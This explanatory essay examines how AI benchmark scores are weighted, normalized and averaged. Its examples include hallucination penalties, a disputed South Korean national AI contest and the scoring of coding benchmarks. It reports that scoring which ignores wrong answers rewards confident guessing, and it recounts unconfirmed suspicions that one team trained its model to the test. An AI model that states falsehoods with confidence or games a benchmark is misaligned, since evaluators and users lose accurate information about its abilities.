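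The model describes each item by its welfare value w, its improvability x and its variance s. Welfare is how much society gains when AI models get one point better on the item. Improvability is how many points the developer gains for each unit of weight, which is high if progress is easy. Variance measures how much the score varies by chance, for instance between training runs. The model also includes r, the developer's dislike of risk.

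With a single item of weight v, the developer's best response raises the expected score by xv and costs ½xv². The risk costs another ½rsv². The designer wants the largest surplus of social value over both costs:

W(v) = wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so wx − xv − rsv = 0, and

v* = w × x / (x + rs)

The best weight is thus the welfare value, reduced by a factor that depends on how hard the item is to improve and how noisy its score is. If w, x and r are all 1, an item with a variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with a variance of 1 gets 0.5. Without noise, the weight is w, however hard the item is to improve. Difficulty matters only because a risk-averse developer will not put much effort into slow progress that bad luck could cancel out.

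Training for one item often improves others as well. With many items, a matrix M records these joint effects, Σ holds the variances and covariances, and w and v become lists of values. The rule keeps its form:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

Haupt and colleagues estimate a stand-in for each of the three quantities on OLMES, a suite that includes MMLU and several other multiple-choice tests. They don't calculate v* for a real benchmark, which would require a value for r, among other things. Their stand-in for welfare comes from a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model then matched test items to the work activities they draw on. By weight, only 6% of the matches were to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant, while more than a quarter were to activities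 where they wanted little or no AI.

To measure improvability, they compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of each kind of training. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, reinforcement learning 35% and pretraining 14%. The items that depended on pretraining cost a median of $250,000 to improve, compared with $8,500 for those that responded best to fine-tuning. If all items counted equally, a developer would therefore have good reason to concentrate on the ones that fine-tuning improves. To measure variance, they compared eight existing runs of an even smaller model that differed only in their random starting points. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a text, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after allowing for difficulty.

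Their most striking result is that for every one of the 52 math items in the welfare analysis, some general-knowledge item was better by both of the workers' criteria. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all but eight of the 317 items, including about 97% of the general-knowledge items, were worse than some other item by both criteria. Eight items drawn at random would include no math nearly a quarter of the time. The comparison of whole distributions is more convincing. Math items scored lower at almost every level, though for automation the difference was only just statistically significant.

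The survey covers only what workers want from AI in their jobs, so it doesn't show that benchmarks should drop mathematics. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out consumers, students, scientists and any effects on safety. Because the value judgment in the formula is w, a designer who cared mostly about scientific discovery could use the same formula and arrive at very different weights.

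### What a wrong answer should cost

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs λ points and an abstention scores zero. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − λ(1 − p)

points from answering. This is better than zero when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Answer if confidence is above |
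|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The penalty sets another exchange rate, between right and wrong answers. When λ is 9, a model needs nine right answers to make up for one wrong one. That may suit questions about drug doses, but it would be far too strict for suggesting café names.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions would score 60 if it left the rest blank, and about 70 if it guessed. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that rewarding guesses in this way encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument formally and lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the widely cited tests that give no credit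 for admitting uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence target in each test's instructions. A target of 75% would correspond to a penalty of three points for a wrong answer. The same model could then do best at every target by answering only when its confidence is above the stated level. Without a stated target, the developer has to guess how heavily mistakes will be penalized and train the model accordingly. Kalai and colleagues also want targets in established tests such as SWE-bench, since a separate test of hallucination does little to discourage guessing if all the others still reward it. The right target would vary by task, though. A programmer can often run a proposed fix and discard it if it fails, so a wrong attempt may waste only some time.

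AA-Omniscience shows how much the penalty can matter. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original test asked 6,000 difficult factual questions and told models that abstaining was better than being wrong. It scores them by

Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This sets λ at 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. Partly correct answers count as zero, the same as abstentions. Some results from the first round follow, with the wrong answers worked out from the published rates:

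| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index, which is computed from the same answers. The penalty for wrong answers doesn't have to be severe to change the order. Claude overtakes GPT-5 when the penalty reaches about a sixth of a point per wrong answer, and overtakes Grok 4 at just under 0.4 points.

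A higher penalty for wrong answers would also improve the ranking of a model that refused to answer anything. Such a model would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. With a penalty of 1.2 points per wrong answer, it would have beaten Claude 4.1 Opus. Even the most cautious model tested, however, attempted 42% of the questions. Scores have since risen, and in October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led a revised version of the test with 48.

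The Intelligence Index doesn't use this combined score. Instead, it gives accuracy 10% of the weight and the non-hallucination rate 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. This split also penalizes wrong answers, though less obviously. With Claude 4.1 Opus's results and 100 questions, replacing an abstention with a right answer would add about 0.062 points to the index, and replacing it with a wrong answer would subtract 0.078. The model should therefore answer only when it is at least 56% confident. For GPT-5 the threshold would be about 71%, and for a model that had so far answered nothing it would be 33%. There is no obvious reason for a model's past errors to change how confident it needs to be about the next question.

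The split also rewards models for not answering. A model that never answered would have a perfect non-hallucination rate and earn 5 index points, slightly more than the 4.9 that GPT-5's results would earn. The incentive is different on HLE-Diamond, which has 10% of the index's weight. Models have to state their confidence there, but the score depends only on whether the answer is right, so a model should always guess.

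Although non-hallucination has only 5% of the weight, it can separate models that are otherwise close. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement accounts for about two points of Astra's six-point lead over Sol in version 4.3.

In its indexes for particular professions, described in *Capability Indexes Methodology*, Artificial Analysis gives non-hallucination a weight of 15% each in law and finance, 10% in healthcare, and 5% in strategy and operations. These weights follow frequency of use, which may be why healthcare gets less than law. But frequency is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake does. An invented drug dose can do more harm than an invented court case, even if doctors ask for doses less often than lawyers ask for precedents.

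## How can rescaling the scores change who wins?

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Scores may be percentages, chess-style ratings, dollars earned or marks out of five, and an evaluator has to put them on a common scale before adding them, a step called *normalization*. Evaluators sometimes rescale percentages too, because 60% may be a poor result on one test and a record on another.

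The common methods all have the same form. If s(m,t) is the score of model m on task t, the normalized score is

x(m,t) = (s(m,t) − a(t)) / r(t)

Here a(t) is the score that becomes zero, and r(t) is the number of original points in one unit of the new scale.

| Method | Zero point, a(t) | Unit, r(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | 0 | 100 |
| Distance above chance | score from guessing | 100 minus score from guessing |
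| Share of the best score | 0 | best model's score |
| Min-max | worst model's score | best score minus worst score |
| Z-score | mean score | standard deviation of scores |
| Reference model | 0 | reference model's score |

If every model is scored on every task, changing a task's unit can change the order of models in a weighted mean, but changing its zero point can't, because that shifts every model's total by the same amount. One original point on task t adds w(t)/r(t) to the total, where w(t) is the task's weight and r(t) is its unit, so halving the unit has the same effect as doubling the weight.

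In the invented example, with the three tasks weighted equally, the choice of method changes the winner:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | 60.0 | 65.0 | 62.3 |
| Share of the best score | 75.0 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Min-max (× 100) | 33.3 | 58.9 | 36.7 |
| Z-score | −0.19 | 0.35 | −0.16 |

Model C comes first when each score is divided by the best score on the same test. The best Swahili score is 60 and the best English score is 90, so a point in Swahili counts one and a half times as much as a point in English, even though the published weights would still be one third each.

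The reference model need not be the best one, and changing the reference can also change who wins. If A is the reference, C has the highest average ratio, with 125% to B's 113%. If C is the reference, B leads with 103%. Multiplying the ratios instead of averaging them would give the same order for every reference. Even with a fixed reference model, as in AA-Briefcase, the evaluator has to choose a unit. If Artificial Analysis divided the Elo ratings by 1,000 instead of 2,000, each Elo point would count twice as much, although the test's published weight would still be 15%.

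Unlike fixed units, min-max units can change when a new model is added. Suppose a fourth model joins the example with 70 in English, 0 in coding and 40 in Swahili. The gap between the best and worst coding scores grows from 20 points to 80, so differences in coding among the first three models now count a quarter as much. C's combined score rises from 36.7 to 59.2 and overtakes B's, which stays at 58.9, even though neither model's own test scores have changed.

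Choosing a unit is a value judgment about which differences matter. Raw percentages work well when a point means about the same thing on every test, such as one more job in a hundred done properly. Min-max scaling makes the gap between the best and worst models count equally on every test, even if that gap is two points on one test and 40 on another. This is hard to defend unless the evaluator cares only about how models compare with each other. Some rules avoid units by using only the order of the models on each task.

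### Adjusting for chance

Adjusting for chance has a better factual basis than most rescaling. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. Its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)c

and solving for k gives

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The adjusted score therefore estimates the share of questions a model can answer without guessing. A model that gets 50% on a yes-or-no test may be guessing every time, while one that gets 50% on open-ended questions can probably answer about half of them without guessing. The formula is only approximate, since a model that can rule out some options does better than blind guessing.

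Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adopted this method in June 2024 for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models that has since closed. The first version averaged raw scores. The second version rescaled scores on each of six tests so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect score earned 100, then averaged the results. One raw point became 1.33 points on GPQA, which has four options per question, and about 1.11 on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. It remained 1 point on a test of open-ended math problems. A raw point on GPQA therefore raised the average by about a third more than a raw point on the math test, although both tests had a nominal weight of one sixth.

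Rescaling a test so that random guessing scores zero can reverse a ranking. Say model G scores 80 on a yes-or-no test and 40 on a test with open answers, while model H scores 70 and 52. On raw scores, H wins with an average of 61 to G's 60. Rescaling the yes-or-no test turns G's 80 into 60 and H's 70 into 40, so G wins by 50 to 46. If the yes-or-no score is part guesswork, the second result is better, but an evaluator who accepts the new scale should still check whether the weights need to change.

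### Nominal and effective weights

The *nominal weight* of a component is the share that an index's formula assigns to it. Its *effective weight* is its influence on the final order, which also depends on how widely its scores spread. For example, if a test has a weight of 40% and all the models score between 95 and 96 on it, it can separate two models by at most 0.4 points in the total. A test with a weight of 10% and scores from 20 to 60 can separate them by up to 4 points, ten times as much, with a quarter of the nominal weight.

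Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013), proposed a way to measure this influence in composite indices. For an index S and a component x(t), they calculate

Main effect of t = Var(E[S | x(t)]) / Var(S)

A component's main effect is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if the component were held fixed. If the index and the component are linearly related, it equals their squared correlation. Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that a component's declared importance was often very different from its main effect. In many cases, changing the weights could not fix this, because the components were correlated with each other.

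AI benchmarks tend to lose effective weight as models improve. Once all the leading models score about 95% on a test, it hardly affects their overall ranking, whatever its nominal weight. Min-max scaling or z-scores restore its influence, but they also magnify differences that may be due to luck. If the scores on a 100-question test range from 95 to 96, min-max scaling turns a one-question difference into a 100-point difference on a scale from 0 to 100.

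A gap between nominal and effective weights can be reasonable. If every model is equally good at translation, translation shouldn't affect which one a buyer chooses, even if the buyer needs it every day. The problem is that people expect a component weighted at 40% to have 40% of the influence.

### South Korea's national AI contest

Effective weights help explain how South Korea's contest could eliminate Motif in August 2026 even though Motif led the Artificial Analysis index by ten points. The second round compared LG's K-Exaone 2.0, SK Telecom's A.X K2, Upstage's Solar Open 2 and Motif 3, according to NewsTomato's *모티프, 독파모 2차 평가서 탈락…LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존* (2026).

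Besides the index, the total had four components. A national benchmark, worth 15 points, covered eight areas, including mathematics, Korean and safety. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points for each team's technology, achievements and plans, with the highest and lowest marks removed before averaging. Finally, 49 executives of AI startups and 185 members of the public rated the models from 1 to 5, for up to 15 and 10 points. Kim reported the raw scores as well as the points. In this table, the raw score comes before the arrow:

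| Component (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Largest gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 35.0 → 8.8 | 37.4 → 9.4 | 31.0 → 7.8 | 47.4 → 11.9 | 4.1 |
| National benchmark (15) | 728.7 → 13.4 | 732.4 → 13.3 | 705.8 → 12.8 | 702.8 → 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Expert committee (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 2.4 |
| Startup executives (15) | 189 → 11.6 | 176 → 10.8 | 184 → 11.3 | 137 → 8.4 | 3.2 |
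| Public panel (10) | 698 → 7.5 | 675 → 7.3 | 701 → 7.6 | 528 → 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 4.8 |

The ministry seems to have used raw percentages for the index and both panels. It multiplied the index by a quarter and divided each panel's total by the highest total possible. This happened to help Motif a little, because the lowest rating was 1, not 0. A model that every panelist gave the lowest rating would still have earned a fifth of the panel points. If a rating of 1 had counted as zero, LG's lead over Motif would have grown from 3.2 points to about 4.4.

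On the national benchmark, Upstage had the highest raw total, but SK Telecom received more points. Multiplying every total by the same number can't reverse their order, so either the conversion involved something else, perhaps unequal weights for the eight areas, or one of the published figures is wrong. The 0.1-point difference did not affect the final ranking.

The gaps between the best and worst teams give a rough idea of the effective weights:

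| Component | Nominal weight | Share of the five gaps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25% | 33% |
| National benchmark | 15% | 6% |
| Expert committee | 35% | 20% |
| Startup executives | 15% | 26% |
| Public panel | 10% | 15% |

By this measure, the index had more influence than any other component, and more than its nominal weight would suggest. The committee could award the most points, but it gave all four teams between 77% and 84% of them. The two panels together had 25% of the nominal weight but accounted for 41% of the combined gaps, and both put Motif last by a wide margin.

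### What other scales would have done

Different conversions would have changed who was eliminated. Only the first row below is official. The other rows are new calculations from the published figures, using the raw index scores and the rounded points for the other components.

| Conversion | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Index only: best team gets 25 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 |
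| Index only: min-max | 67.9 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 78.9 |
| All five: share of the best score | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| All five: min-max | 77.7 | 71.5 | 60.7 | 25.0 |

If the ministry had given the best team on the index all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. With min-max scaling of the index, Motif would have won the round. But both conversions in effect greatly increase the index's weight. Under the ministry's conversion, the index would need a nominal weight of about 41% to produce the same order as scaling to the best team, and 67% to match min-max scaling. Motif would have avoided last place with any weight above about 37%.

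Motif stays last when the same scaling method applies to all five components. Scaling to the best score leaves it only about 0.6 points behind LG, a gap that slightly higher marks from the committee could have closed. Min-max scaling leaves it far behind, because the lowest team on each component gets zero and Motif was lowest on four. Z-scores also put it last. Arguing that Motif should have placed higher therefore requires a reason to rescale only the index.

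One possible reason is that the index is so hard that offering 25 points for it looks odd, since nobody can get near them. Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 66 in early September, would have earned only 16.5 of those points, while even Motif received 27.1 of the committee's 35. But low scores across the board don't change the order, because only the gaps between teams affect it, and the index already had the largest gap.

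### Was the compression unfair?

Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk. Nearly all of the shrinkage came from multiplying the index by a quarter, since the published scores show that LG beat Motif by just 0.1 points on the national benchmark. Before the detailed scores came out, Park (2026), in *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, had suspected that the national benchmark erased most of the lead.

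The expert committee's scores were more compressed than the index, with a largest gap of 7% of the available points compared with 16%. Motif had a better case against the panels, where the gaps were 21% and 19%. Because the panels' votes were so damaging, Motif's question about whether people had rated the models blind probably deserved more attention than the conversion formula did.

이 (2026), in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, defended the compression as a correction. 이 cites Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who finds the index useful for rough comparisons but is unsure what a particular difference in scores means. 이 argues that carrying such uncertain gaps directly into the points would be a statistical error. But the ministry did carry them over directly, by multiplying each score by a quarter. Multiplication shrinks real differences and errors by the same proportion, so it doesn't make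 the scores more reliable.

Doubts about an index are a better argument for giving it a low weight, and 이 makes that argument too. 이 considers 20% to 30% reasonable for an outside index used to check whether a model qualifies, and argues that no single private index should be able to decide a national contest. This index also tests only English. These are sensible reasons for giving it 25 points, though they don't explain why the committee should have 35. 이 concedes that ten experts are a small sample and that their reasoning is hard to reproduce.

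The ministry defended its weights mainly by appealing to the project's purpose. In *과기정통부, 독파모 평가 '공정성·기업 보호' 최우선…"투명한 절차로 이의신청 심의*, 남 (2026) reports that Kim Kyung-man, the head of the ministry's AI policy office, accepted that Motif's index score was good and that the index was credible. But the ministry also wanted to test Korean, safety and reliability, and Kim Kyung-man said that building a good model and putting it to use could be different abilities. In *National AI Team Fails at ‘Point Allocation Design’*, Kim (2026) objected that usability depends partly on the software around a model, and asked whether the project wanted a world-class model or the one most useful now. No conversion formula could settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

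The ministry also said that the teams had agreed to the criteria, which it announced on June 17. 최, 안 and 서 (2026) report in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* that, according to the ministry, no team had objected to the final version before the evaluation. This is a strong answer to the charge that the ministry changed the rules to suit the result, but a weaker one to the complaint about scale, because a team that accepts 25 points for an index can't know how far apart the scores will be. The ministry also used a version of the index that Artificial Analysis announced only in late June. The teams would have had a much better idea of what they were agreeing to if the ministry had published the conversion formulas with the points and tried them on the first-round scores.

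### Training to the test, and the outcome

Motif's rivals questioned the index score itself. AfterQuery, an American company that supplies training data, had announced on LinkedIn that it was the only data partner for Motif 3. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) quotes unnamed employees of competing companies who suspected "benchmaxing", or designing data and training to raise the score on particular benchmarks. One of them challenged Motif to publish its scores from before and after the partnership. Motif replied that the purpose was to improve the model's performance as an agent, not only its benchmark scores.

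There is little evidence of cheating. Park reports that the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and that Artificial Analysis found no evidence of "systematic memorization or overfitting". 이 writes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index, but that Motif denied any separate training to raise its score and nobody had confirmed any wrongdoing. Motif 3 could still be better at the kinds of tasks in the index than at similar work elsewhere. That would be a reason to trust the score less, and it might help to explain why users liked the model less than one would expect from its score. A weaker website or a less familiar brand might also help to explain this.

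Whatever Motif did, a higher effective weight for the index would give every team a stronger incentive to train for it. But an employee of one rival told 장 and colleagues that reducing the benchmarks' share would increase that of the experts or users, which could make matters worse because the experts' scoring was already unclear.

유 (2026) reports in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* that Motif at first accepted its elimination, then changed its mind and asked for the detailed scores, the reason for giving the index 25 points, the experts' criteria and the method of the user tests. The ministry had initially named only the teams that advanced, and two days later added the leader and the top score for each component. It published all the teams' scores on August 27, after the other teams had agreed.

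On September 10, the agency handling the objection notified Motif that it had dismissed the case. *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement* (Kim, 2026) reports that Motif had submitted six pages and received a single line in reply. *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (김, 2026) reports that the notice gave no reasons, but that the ministry promised to explain the decision to Motif separately. Motif had already said that it would not take part in the third round, whatever the outcome. Lee reports that the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid, and had promised to look for improvements.

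## Can a strength make up for a failure?

If the ministry had given the Artificial Analysis index enough weight, Motif's lead on that index would have made up for its last place on the other four components. Any weighted mean allows this, because points gained on one task offset points lost on another at a fixed rate, however low a score already is. A model can therefore fail a task completely and still win. *Compensation* is the degree to which a high score on one task can offset a low score on another. An evaluator can limit it by using a different kind of mean.

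The *power mean* covers the usual options in one formula:

M(p) = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

The evaluator raises each score to the power p, averages the results and reverses the power to return to the original scale. At p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the *geometric mean*, which for n tasks is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it is the *harmonic mean*, or n divided by the sum of 1/s. As p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. In the invented example, with equal weights:

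| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 60.0 | 65.0 | 62.3 |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 54.5 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 49.1 | 56.0 | 62.3 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 30 | 35 | 60 |

C's scores are so even that its first three means hardly differ, while B's total falls because of its weak Swahili score. C overtakes B when p is below about 0.35.

The value judgment is clearer as an exchange rate. If a model scores x on one task and y on another, a small gain on the first is worth

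(y/x)^(1 − p)

times as much as the same gain on the second. Model A scores 30 in Swahili and 90 in English, so a Swahili point is worth one English point under the arithmetic mean, three under the geometric mean and nine under the harmonic mean. A lower p gives more weight to improving the weakest task, whichever task that is. This differs from giving Swahili a higher weight, which would apply to every model, including those that are already good at it.

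### Inequality between people and between tasks

Economists use the same formula for incomes. In 1970 Anthony Atkinson proposed measuring inequality by finding the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good for society as the actual unequal incomes. That income is a power mean of the actual incomes with p = 1 − ε, where ε measures how strongly society dislikes inequality. If ε is zero, only the average matters.

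The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010 so that a good result in one dimension would no longer fully make up for a poor one in another. The economist Martin Ravallion objected because the new index put a far lower money value on a year of life in poor countries than in rich ones. In a very poor country, the income component is so low that a small rise in income can make up for a substantial loss of life expectancy.

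Benchmarks can have the same problem. Suppose a model answers one of 50 Swahili questions correctly and scores 2%. A second correct answer would double that score, which under the geometric mean would make up for a fall in English from 90% to 45%. Few users would accept that trade. The geometric mean limits how far strengths can offset a very low score, but it also gives tiny gains near zero a very large weight.

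The parallel with incomes is also weaker than the shared formula suggests. Income inequality matters because some people are poor, but nobody is necessarily worse off because a model codes better than it translates. The parallel is stronger when low scores mean that the model works poorly for a particular group of people, such as Swahili speakers.

### Technical reasons for choosing a mean

Some arguments for a particular mean are about arithmetic, not values. As the invented example showed, changing the reference can change which system wins when ratios are averaged. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) argued that computer scientists should avoid such problems by using the geometric mean to average normalized results. In an example from the textbook chapter *Choosing the Right Mean*, the arithmetic mean makes whichever of two computers is the reference look 5.05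 times as fast as the other.

A consistent answer isn't always useful, though. If computer X needs 1 second for one program and 1,000 for another, while computer Y needs 10 and 100, their geometric means are equal. But Y is the better buy for someone who runs each program once, because it finishes both in 110 seconds, while X takes 1,001.

For speedups, the harmonic mean often has a concrete meaning. Suppose two programs each take an hour, and an AI agent makes one ten times as fast and leaves the other unchanged. Together they now take 66 minutes instead of 120, so the pair runs 1.8 times as fast. The harmonic mean of 10 and 1 is also 1.8, while the geometric mean is 3.2 and the arithmetic mean is 5.5.

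Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, tested how much 16 coding agents could speed up 32 scientific programs. Their main score is the average share of running time saved, which always ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean of their speedups, if failures and slowdowns count as no change. They also report the geometric mean, and the top two agents swap places:

| | Running time saved | Geometric mean speedup |
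|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94× |

The provider's safety system stopped three of Opus's runs, and Liu and colleagues counted them as failures. Opus saved 65.6% of the original running time on its other 29 tasks. Its large speedups made up for the failures under the geometric mean, because every doubling of speed counts the same. They did not make up for them when measured by time saved, because going from 10 to 20 times as fast saves only another 5% of the original running time. The geometric means are close and come from one run per task, so Opus's lead on that measure is not very secure.

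Percentages of right answers need a different argument, because neither the problem with reference machines nor the calculation of total running time applies to them. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right on one task and 50 of 100 on another has answered 70% of all 200 questions correctly, which is the arithmetic mean of its two scores.

But the geometric mean has a good technical justification when one job needs several abilities at once. Suppose an assistant has to understand a request in English, write the code and explain it in Swahili, and its chances of success at each step match the scores in the invented example. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the job is the product of the three scores, so C completes 24% of jobs, B 22% and A 16%. Ranking models by this product gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean. A buyer who can send each task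 to a different model only needs to know which model is best at each task, so a model's weaknesses at other tasks don't matter.

### Did humans still lead in 2021?

GLUE and SuperGLUE were the leading tests of English language understanding around 2020, and by 2021 several models had higher averages than humans on both. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) recalculated the rankings with geometric and harmonic means. On GLUE, humans rose from 16th place to first. On SuperGLUE, the model DeBERTa led humans 90.3 to 89.8 on the official average, but humans led 88.7 to 87.6 on the geometric mean. The paper concluded that models had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

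Humans came first on SuperGLUE under the new means because those means include two diagnostic tests on which humans did much better than DeBERTa, not because the type of mean changed. The official average covers only the other eight tasks. Humans also lead on the plain average of all ten, by 89.4 to 88.3, but DeBERTa leads under all three means when the diagnostic tests are left out.

The GLUE result is also in doubt. *VOTE’N’RANK*, a later paper by Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, including Shavrina, found that the geometric mean left GLUE's top seven unchanged, with humans still outside it. Rofin and colleagues do question whether a strength on one task should make up for a weakness on another, but that is separate from whether models had matched humans. On two multilingual suites, XTREME and XGLUE, Shavrina and Malykh themselves found no change in the order because the gaps between models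 were too large.

### What to do about zeros

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) use the harmonic mean to combine scores on the 23 reasoning tasks in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They want a general reasoner to be capable across the full range of tasks, and they think an ordinary average can overstate the ability of a model that excels at only some of them. The choice reverses the order of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. R1 has the higher plain average, 35.2 to 24.4, but the lower harmonic mean, 6.8 to 9.8.

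R1 scored zero on two tasks, and a single zero makes a harmonic mean zero. Kazemi and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to every score, but the two zeros still supply 59% of the sum of reciprocals that determines R1's result. Adding 10 instead would put R1 ahead again, by 27.2 to 25.4, and there is no obvious reason to prefer 1. The very low scores may also be a poor measure of reasoning, because Kazemi and colleagues found that models scoring below chance had mostly broken down partway through long solutions and given no final answer that the testers could extract.

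In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) combines scores for ten broad abilities using the power mean, and calls its exponent, p, the compensability exponent. GPT-5 gets 58% under the arithmetic mean, 16% under the geometric mean and 0% under the harmonic mean. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and Fourati replaces that zero with a millionth of a perfect score. Replacing it with a hundredth instead would raise the geometric mean to about 40%, so the 16% reflects the choice of replacement as much as it does GPT-5's abilities.

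Fourati argues that human abilities depend on each other, and that a system without long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. This is a reasonable view of what "general" means, but it doesn't imply that poor memory makes a model less useful for translating a letter. Fourati also proposes averaging the results over all values of the exponent p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. This avoids choosing a single exponent, but somebody still has to choose the range, which is also a value judgment.

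A very low score can decide a comparison even when no score is zero. In Fourati's second dataset, which covers 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 on the arithmetic mean but trails by 39.7 to 42.3 on the geometric mean. GPT-5.1 would lead on both means without one test of understanding screenshots, on which it scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2.

### Two ways to score the same code

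GSO and SWE-fficiency both ask coding agents to make real software run faster and compare the result with a human programmer's improvement. In *GSO* (2025), the human's version sets the target speed. An agent gets full credit if its patch, the change it makes to the code, is correct and reaches that target, and no credit otherwise.

In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) divide the agent's speedup by the expert's. If the expert made a program five times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 0.24. They raise any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, then take the harmonic mean over 498 tasks. They prefer ratios to a pass rate because ratios reward agents for beating the experts and leave agents room to improve for longer.

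The harmonic mean is 498, the number of tasks, divided by the sum of 1/ratio. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to that sum, and a task at the floor adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and was at the floor on the other would score 0.33. Ma and colleagues introduced the floor to stop near-zero ratios from dominating the score, but *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* found that they still dominate it. For each of eight submissions, the worst ten tasks made up between 59% and 83% of the sum. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 0.225, and would have scored about 0.34 without its worst task.

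SWE-fficiency also treats a failed patch as if it left the program unchanged. A failure therefore adds 500 to the sum if the expert made the program 500 times as fast, but only 2 if the expert doubled its speed. This would give the right total running time if every program took equally long after the expert's work, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

The same study rescored identical outputs in several ways. In this table, the second column raises the floor to 0.5, and the last counts the tasks on which the agent beat the expert, which is close to GSO's rule:

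| Model in the submission | Harmonic mean, floor 0.001 | Harmonic mean, floor 0.5 | Tasks faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 (1st) | 0.904 (3rd) | 212 (5th) |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 (2nd) | 0.867 (5th) | 228 (4th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 (3rd) | 0.952 (1st) | 258 (2nd) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 (4th) | 0.944 (2nd) | 259 (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 (5th) | 0.767 (7th) | 164 (7th) |
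| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 (6th) | 0.818 (6th) | 185 (6th) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 (7th) | 0.888 (4th) | 235 (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 (8th) | 0.613 (8th) | 38 (8th) |

Raising the floor reversed eight of the 28 pairs of models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each passed Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3 Flash passed Sonnet 4.5. Counting the tasks on which the agent beat the expert reversed 11 pairs relative to the official ranking.

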